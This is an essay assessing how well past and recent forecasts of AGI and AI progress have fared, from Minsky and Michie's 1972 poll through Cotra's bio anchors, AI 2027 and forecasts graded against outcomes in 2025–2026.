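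In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This was the most extreme forecast of the period, but it may have been invented. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, got other things wrong. He wrote that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence, and that forecast also failed.

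### What other researchers expected

Most early AI researchers published no date. The best evidence of what they thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Michie charted the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), and *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) gave them as percentages. Of those who replied, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

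The first two groups, more than half of the total, were wrong, though the third may still be right. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that respondents in almost every survey since had expected a shorter wait, usually thirty to forty years. The poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so people who expected AGI in 35 years may have chosen fifty. Even so, these researchers were no more optimistic than their successors. Michie warned that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting how fast the field would develop.

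Some well-known scientists had been doubtful even earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might take a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. This describes today's neural networks fairly well, although they run on ordinary digital chips. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a critique of AI research that Muehlhauser considers largely correct.

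Muehlhauser guesses that he would have sided with the sceptics if he had studied the field for more than forty hours at the time, but might have believed Simon and Minsky if he had studied it for less than fifteen. He admits he can't be sure, since he knows what happened later.

He also points out that AI researchers have not promised human-level machines in every decade, contrary to common belief. The investment boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. A collection of forecasts he cites contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues about inflated expectations. The early failed forecasts are therefore more like one wave of optimism, led by a few prominent people, than a long series of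 false alarms.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the most cited study of old forecasts, found that they cluster around twenty years ahead, whoever makes them. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two other researchers had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of the range if the forecast gave one, or the year to which it gave a 50% chance.

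About a third of the forecasts by supposed experts (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. The popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying failed their test, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

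The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala, who accept the correction, had used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority as opposed to, say, a model. Ray Kurzweil and several other people therefore appeared in both groups. After sorting the forecasters by occupation, Armstrong got a different result:

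| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 forecasts, after Grace's group removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added a few forecasts. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups are small, but occupation clearly mattered. The other AI researchers were probably more representative, but if AGI arrives in the next few years, the people working on AGI will have been closer.

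People who volunteer a forecast in public also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts suggests that people with exciting opinions are more likely to announce them. This could help explain why the famous forecasts of the 1960s were so much more optimistic than Michie's poll.

The resemblance between failed forecasts and all forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that every year a third of forecasters say ten years, a third say twenty and a third say thirty. Only the ten-year forecasts made in 1995 would have failed by 2012. Failed forecasts would therefore tend to predict shorter waits than forecasts overall, even if forecasters' habits never changed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that if the failed forecasts look like the whole collection, older and newer forecasters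 probably behaved differently.

Forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for AGI. People may have been repeating a convenient number and ignoring what had happened since, but a sensible forecaster could also keep predicting the same wait. Someone who sees a 3% chance of AGI in each year, provided that it hasn't arrived yet, will always see a 50% chance that it arrives within about 23 years, so their predicted date will move a year later every year even if they make no mistake.

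Armstrong and Sotala's general argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they get quick feedback on many similar cases, and AGI forecasters get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which is much harder to predict.

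### Forecasts from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated how much computation it would take to do the work of the human retina, scaled the figure up to the whole brain and got about 10 trillion operations a second. Given how fast computers were improving, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers reached it soon after 2000, and a graphics card costing about $700 reached it in 2017.

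Moravec was therefore too cautious about hardware, but no program with human abilities appeared when the hardware did. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a similar argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. Armstrong and Sotala object that such forecasts work only if the forecaster can show that AI needs no new insights, a step that many forecasters leave out.

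Ajeya Cotra tried to fill part of this gap in her 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a system able to transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whereas Moravec had asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain. Her median estimate was about 2050.

Her method has three steps. The first is to estimate how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. In simplified form:

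operations = speed of the model × number of examples × time per example

The human brain may do something like 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Cotra assumed that a machine would need about ten times as many. The time per example is how long the model has to act before it can tell how well it did. When a model predicts the next word, it finds out almost at once, but a model that plans a research project might wait months. With a round figure of 10¹⁵ examples and 10⁴ seconds (about three hours) for each:

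10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁴ = 10³⁵ operations

The second step is to project how much computing a developer could afford. Under assumptions close to Cotra's, a developer spends $1 billion on one training run in 2025 and doubles this every two years until the spending reaches 1% of the American economy, in about 2042. Computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, and better methods halve the number of operations needed every three years. In 2025 the developer could then afford the equivalent of about 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods. That figure would grow 2.3-fold a year until 2042 and 1.7-fold a year after that.

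The third step is to find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Cotra didn't rely on a single requirement. She gave weight to several, some based on neural networks and others on biology. This table applies the same growth rates to five of them, with rounded figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain does from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | Before 2025 |
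| Neural network, ten seconds per example | 10³² | 2038 |
| Neural network, three hours per example | 10³⁵ | 2049 |
| Neural network, four months per example | 10³⁸ | 2062 |
| What all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2075 |

Changing one assumption, the time per example, from ten seconds to four months moves the date by 24 years. The right value was unknown in 2020 and still is. Taken literally, the first row has failed, because training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations as a growing child's brain performs. Cotra gave that row little weight because machines learn less from each example than children do.

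Some of the other assumptions look too cautious. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power language models need to reach a given performance about every eight months. If Cotra's requirement had fallen at that rate since 2020, the date in the middle row would move from 2049 to 2033. The amount of computing used in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year, twice as fast as this calculation assumes it will grow from 2025. With both changes, the date would be about the end of 2030, if the fourfold growth continued until then.

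These corrections make an early date more plausible, but they don't test the first step, which is the estimate of how much computing power is required. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the brain and evolution are poor guides to this because a machine would use computing power in a completely different way. If he is right, the requirement could be far above or below 10³⁵, and accurate figures for chips and spending would not correct the error.

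### Forecasts that are still open

In a 2011 interview, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median of 2028 was unusually early at the time, but it could still prove right, and it now falls within the range that Hassabis and the AI Futures Project expect.

Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which it has to convince judges in conversation that it is human. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on it. Under the bet's terms, each judge questions the candidates for two hours, which makes the test much harder than the five-minute version computers have already passed. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a machine would fool people at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin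 Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after conversations of that length, so Turing was about 25 years too early.

If Legg and Kurzweil both turn out to be right, that should count as less evidence than two independent successes. Legg has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book shaped his view, so their forecasts share much of their reasoning. There have also been enough forecasts for some to be right by chance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018. If people had picked years at random from a single century, about thirteen of those predictions would still have named the right year.

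It is also too early to judge Cotra's median of 2050 or the fifty-year wait that, according to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters expected in 2020. If AGI arrived in 2028, neither forecast would strictly have failed, because each allowed some chance of an earlier date. But a forecaster who had given 2028 a higher chance would deserve more credit.

Forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked sooner. Researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) expected AI to outdo people at translation by 2024 and at high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022. Levermore (2023) checked the survey's milestones and found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. He thought the results were slight evidence that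 researchers could tell which areas would advance fastest.

### What is known about long-range forecasts

Forecasts about other technologies offer a larger sample than AGI forecasts, but it is hard to learn much from them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many forecasts of ten years or more were too vague to score, and he expected the outcomes of some of the precise ones to be hard to determine. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. He also usually had no simple rule, such as "nothing will change", to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether an accurate forecast had been difficult or easy to make.

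Two studies that scored forecasts are more encouraging. Shannon Fye and colleagues found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and that quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, were more accurate than qualitative judgement. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, which the researchers couldn't explain.

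In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, but found that accuracy differed greatly between forecasts about information technology and forecasts about weapons and other physical systems.

These results give some, but limited, support to people who extrapolate measurable trends in AI. In both studies, judges who already knew the outcomes had to decide what loosely worded forecasts meant. Also, many military technologies develop step by step from existing ones. A forecaster in 1995 who expected better drones in 2020 could start from the drones that already existed, whereas nobody knows how far today's AI systems are from AGI or whether the remaining steps need a new idea.

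Precise questions with short deadlines avoid some of these problems. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had an answer by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). But most such questions are about things like test scores, and someone who predicts next year's scores well may be no better than others at predicting AGI.

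The record of AGI forecasts is also one-sided, because until AGI exists, the only forecasts that can be shown to be wrong are those that named too early a date. Even if half of all forecasts were too early and half too late, someone checking the record the day before AGI arrived would find only the early ones to be wrong.

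## How forecasts made since 2021 have fared

Forecasts of test scores, sales and other near-term events can prove too late as well as too early, so their record is less one-sided than that of AGI forecasts. Most near-term forecasts that have come due since 2021 predicted events later than they happened. The main exceptions are company leaders' boldest claims and forecasts about machines in the physical world.

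### The forecasts that have come due

The forecasts below come from both individuals and larger projects. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI systems' test scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted events over the coming years, decades and century. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, what would happen in 2025.

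| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, August 2021 | 13% on MATH (school competition problems) by mid-2022 | 50% | Too slow |
| Elon Musk, January 2022 | Tesla's cars drive themselves more safely than people in 2022 | They still needed a driver's supervision | Too fast |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Models trained on text never learn some simple physical facts | Chatbots soon answered his example | Wrong |
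| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI reaching Olympiad gold standard in mathematics when it did | July 2025 | Too slow |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | No | Too fast |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40.7% | Right |
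| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion a year between them | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Mostly in programming | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Not across the industry | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
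| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Top AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Todd for LEAP, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (most others said less) | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by September | Too slow |

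Revenue figures are yearly rates. Some deadlines at the end of 2026 haven't arrived, but AI has already passed the forecast values.

### Tests, tournaments and panels

Steinhardt's forecasters predicted scores more accurately on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, than on MATH. They expected the best model to score 57% on MMLU, and it scored 68%. Lifland said in July 2022 that he "and the crowd" had "badly underestimated" progress on both tests, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

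The tournament's forecasters repeated the mistake later that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7%, and AI specialists 24.6%, to four outcomes that later occurred: the scores AI reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and the Olympiad gold.

If the four outcomes were independent, the specialists' probabilities would fit them about 65 times as well as the superforecasters'. But better language models caused all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. Across all 38 questions that had come due, including some on energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had simply assumed that nothing would change or extended the current trend.

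People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent to AI Digest's survey was almost exactly right about FrontierMath and a set of machine-learning research problems. The median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, when the actual result was 81%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, when the actual result was 82%).

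The same respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the "2–3×" growth that many of them expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

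The biggest error was in mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't confirmed, came about 28 years before the median date in AI Impacts' survey. Todd, who thought he was bullish, had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. The forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* has fared better. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. That condition is easier to meet, and the forecast is consistent with an early success.

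Along with her median forecast in January 2026, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be between 15 and 40 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, about 40 hours in early September, is already at the top of her January range. But if the best time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach only about 80 hours by New Year, so her revised forecast may turn out slightly too high.

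### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* contains many predictions precise enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure was moving compared with its pace in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, for example, a change that takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 in reality.

In February, Lifland and colleagues calculated an overall result of about 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, or 75% by averaging over individual predictions. By August, with more data, they had raised their estimate to 70–90%.

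These averages combine very uneven results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise by 13 percentage points by mid-2025, but it rose by 2.5. OpenAI's revenue at the end of that year was slightly higher than the scenario predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace on their published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

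Some of the politics in *AI 2027* hasn't happened. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and made computing power a high priority. The leading American company is also secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Lifland and colleagues see no sign of the Chinese changes, and they doubt that the American company is that secure, since the companies can't yet protect themselves against their own AI agents. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI. They did better on China's technology, which they had placed about six months behind America's. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months, though they suspect the real gap is larger.

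The scenario's most important prediction concerned AI's effect on the speed of AI research. In August, this measure lagged furthest behind the scenario. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from one METR report, much of which Anthropic had redacted, that it was five months ahead, making it one of the scenario's best results. Most of the change came from new information, since in August they had relied on little more than their own estimates and staff surveys.

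Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is much harsher, finding that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* had measured task length using METR's method and warned that real work might differ. Naam accepts a tenfold allowance for specialists' speed, but that still leaves a tenfold error, or about 13 months of progress at the pace METR has recently measured.

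### How the authors' dates moved

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median forecasts at publication were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, but commentators often judge the paper by its title. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers later exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

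| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's earlier changes to his forecast were far larger. His median forecast was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he thought there was an even chance that humanity would pass the point of no return by 2030.

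The forecast dates for an automated coder (AC) also moved earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. In November the whole group gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so its members' medians now fall on both sides of the end of 2027.

### Learning or noise?

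Forecasters should change their minds as evidence arrives, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Someone who expects next month's news to move her date earlier should move it earlier now. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025 (the table omits two of these moves, to 2035 in mid-2024 and to 2032 that December). This run suggests he was reacting too slowly to evidence that AI was improving faster than he had assumed.

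Going back and forth suggests the opposite fault. There is a simple test for it, which uses the probability a forecaster gives to an event by a fixed date. If she reacts correctly to evidence, then by the time the answer is known, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to:

p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability she started with. Suppose she gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance in 2024, 15% in January 2026 and 55% in November 2026. (The figures are invented, but they move in the same way as Kokotajlo's dates.)

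her changes so far: 0.35² + 0.40² ≈ 0.28

expected over the whole life of the forecast: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

She has already exceeded the expected total, and she is about as unsure as when she started. This suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, because even a perfect forecaster sometimes sees evidence that points one way and then the other.

The authors gave good reasons for some of their changes. In 2025 they corrected their model and learned of a METR experiment in which AI had slowed programmers down. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, new models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons that began in 2024. But Lifland has forgotten exactly why he changed his date in January 2024, and he attributes his change later that year partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

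The model's forecasts also depend heavily on guesses about its inputs. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project put two of Lifland's guesses into Kokotajlo's version of the model, one for how fast time horizons are doubling and one for the time horizon an AC needs. This moved the AC's date from June 2028 to December 2029, a shift as large as the one Kokotajlo made between January and April. Another forecaster, commenting on the project's April update, gave his own dates, corrected them after more thought and conceded that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

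The assumptions behind the forecasts from before August 2026 are also less clear. That month, Lifland and colleagues decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Their earlier notes had implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had assumed there would be no slowdowns. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to the early 2030s mostly because he learned that AI was improving far faster than he had assumed in 2021. But a different guess about one input could produce a change of a year or two between quarterly updates.

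### Company leaders, one claim at a time

Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". It wasn't, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He may consider the new forecast fulfilled, since he took the Riemann proof in November as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. It has not been fulfilled under any definition that requires AI to match people at most cognitive work.

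Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the 90% forecast as missed. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, came closest. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, claimed in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer (2026). But Anthropic's published figure for the code it merged in May was "over 80%", so even Anthropic may not have reached 90% eight months after the six-month deadline.

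At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, Observer reports. That forecast is almost due and will probably fail too, since in October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is also still open. Before METR's report came out, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

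Altman's forecast for 2025 is harder to grade, because he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. Programmers adopted agents quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Shoppers showed much less interest, and Observer describes a trial of OpenAI's checkout tool with Walmart as underwhelming.

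The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September and found that only the one about the 2025 Olympiad came true. But it picks "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely than most to be wrong. One of the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, dates from 2016, much earlier than the others. Eric Schmidt, by contrast, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs in mathematics, according to Todd.

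### Sceptics, one claim at a time

Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, Marcus was proved wrong within about a year. But in 2024 he had also offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and he was right about that.

On a podcast in January 2022, LeCun made the unusually precise claim that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. He believed that no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots trained almost entirely on text were answering such questions correctly. Their answers don't show that they have the kind of world model he wants, but they do count against his claim, since he chose the example himself.

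The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen was about right, judging by the institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Human professionals still came out slightly ahead in a separate contest, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the difference was far too small to distinguish from luck.

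Most sceptical claims can't be scored this way. The claim "Language models will not lead to AGI", for example, has no deadline, and nobody could prove it false until AGI arrived.

### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

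His questions favour benchmarks, since FrontierMath, a programming contest and METR's time horizon all consist largely of tasks that a computer can score. "Almost everyone" is also a slight overstatement, because AI Digest's respondents were right about several tests in 2025.

But forecasters underestimated revenue, which is not a benchmark, in every case above, including *AI 2027*. Customers who pay for AI presumably find it useful. LEAP's panellists also slightly underestimated use at work. Todd says most of them expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

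Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This success is less impressive because the forecast would have been right even if AI had stopped improving in 2025. People who expected more visible disruption were too early. AI Digest's median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI notes that some of the respondents who gave much higher figures had expected AI to disrupt the job market.

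Progress in the physical world has more often been slower than forecast. Musk said in January 2022 that he would be "shocked" if Tesla's cars didn't drive themselves more safely than people that year. Waymo runs driverless taxis, though Observer cites reports that it pays delivery workers to close doors that passengers leave open. The tournament's forecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

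The tournament's forecasts of AGI remain open. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median probability as 1% among superforecasters and 9% among AI specialists, though there were only five specialists. Another question asked when a single system would be able to pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning a difficult Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the specialists' was 2046. Given the superforecasters' errors on mathematics, their 1% looks too confident, but nobody can score it before 2030.

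Todd is therefore right that people underestimated how quickly AI would improve at well-defined tasks and how much revenue it would bring in. His evidence doesn't show that they underestimated progress in robotics, or that their forecasts of when AI will do whole jobs without help are too late.

### Why eighteen months say little about ten years

The best evidence for superforecasters' skill covers less than a year, and nobody has run a comparable test over decades. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

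Forecasters' accuracy so far is not a guide to whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people had done on short-range questions and how dangerous they thought the century would be. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

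One reason is that forecasters can agree about the speed of progress and still disagree about the distance left. Suppose three people all expect AI to improve fourfold a year on some measure, but have different ideas of how much improvement AGI needs:

| Improvement needed | Time until AGI |
|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 5 years |
| 1 million-fold | 10 years |
| 1 billion-fold | 15 years |

All three predict an eightfold improvement over the next 18 months. If it happens, all three predictions will be correct, but the result won't show which of the three is right about AGI. Epoch AI describes a real disagreement of this kind between Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. They differ less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores imply about AGI.

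Small errors in the assumed speed of progress also add up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's 2020 report was right about most of its premises, including that more computing power would keep improving AI, but still put AGI about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so this judgement rests on current evidence. An error of a few months per doubling is hard to notice over 18 months, but it can easily move the date by twenty years in a forecast that spans thirty.

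The same period of fast progress can also justify very different changes to a forecast, depending on whether the faster pace lasts. Suppose someone in the spring of 2025 expected AGI in twenty years, and progress over the next 18 months was one and a half times as fast as she assumed. If the extra speed was temporary, AI has made 27 months' worth of the progress she expected in 18, and her date should move nine months earlier, to 2044. If the faster pace lasts, the twenty years shrink to a little over thirteen, and her date should move to 2038.
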